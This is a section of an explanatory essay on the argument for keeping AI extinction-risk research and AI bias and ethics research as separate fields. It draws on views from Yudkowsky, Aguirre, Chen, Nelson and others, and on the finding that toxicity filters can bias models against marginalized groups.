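### The case for staying apart

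Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair should have different names, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". He also suspects that some bias researchers want to broaden the word "safety" to undermine work on preventing extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, made the milder point that people should name the specific problem that worries them.

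Albergotti also argues that no single organization could manage every effect of AI, just as the US agency responsible for workplace safety does not also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Combining the subjects could also expose work on biological or nuclear weapons to political fights over diversity and content moderation.

Some people on the ethics side are wary of a merger. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, worried that policy had become anchored to the idea of "safe AI", even as US Vice President Kamala Harris stressed threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. If the fields merged under the name of safety, researchers might have to present a concern about power or justice as a safety problem before anyone would act on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but accept that it could sometimes weaken governance, and that confrontation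 can expose assumptions that polite cooperation would not.

Nelson disputes the history used to argue for a narrow definition. She told Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms already covered a wide range of harms, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also defend a broad definition, one that includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They would judge each project on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm.

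The strongest arguments for keeping the two fields separate concern names, budgets and responsibilities. An auditor of bank loans, for example, needs to know lending law and has little use for research on shutdown buttons for AI systems. The two groups can still share methods, just as epidemiologists and fairness researchers both use Pearl's causal graphs though they work in different fields.

Working separately does more harm when one community's safeguard affects the other's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalized groups. A team that tests only for toxicity would record the result as an improvement, and a separate fairness team might not find the bias until people were already using the model.
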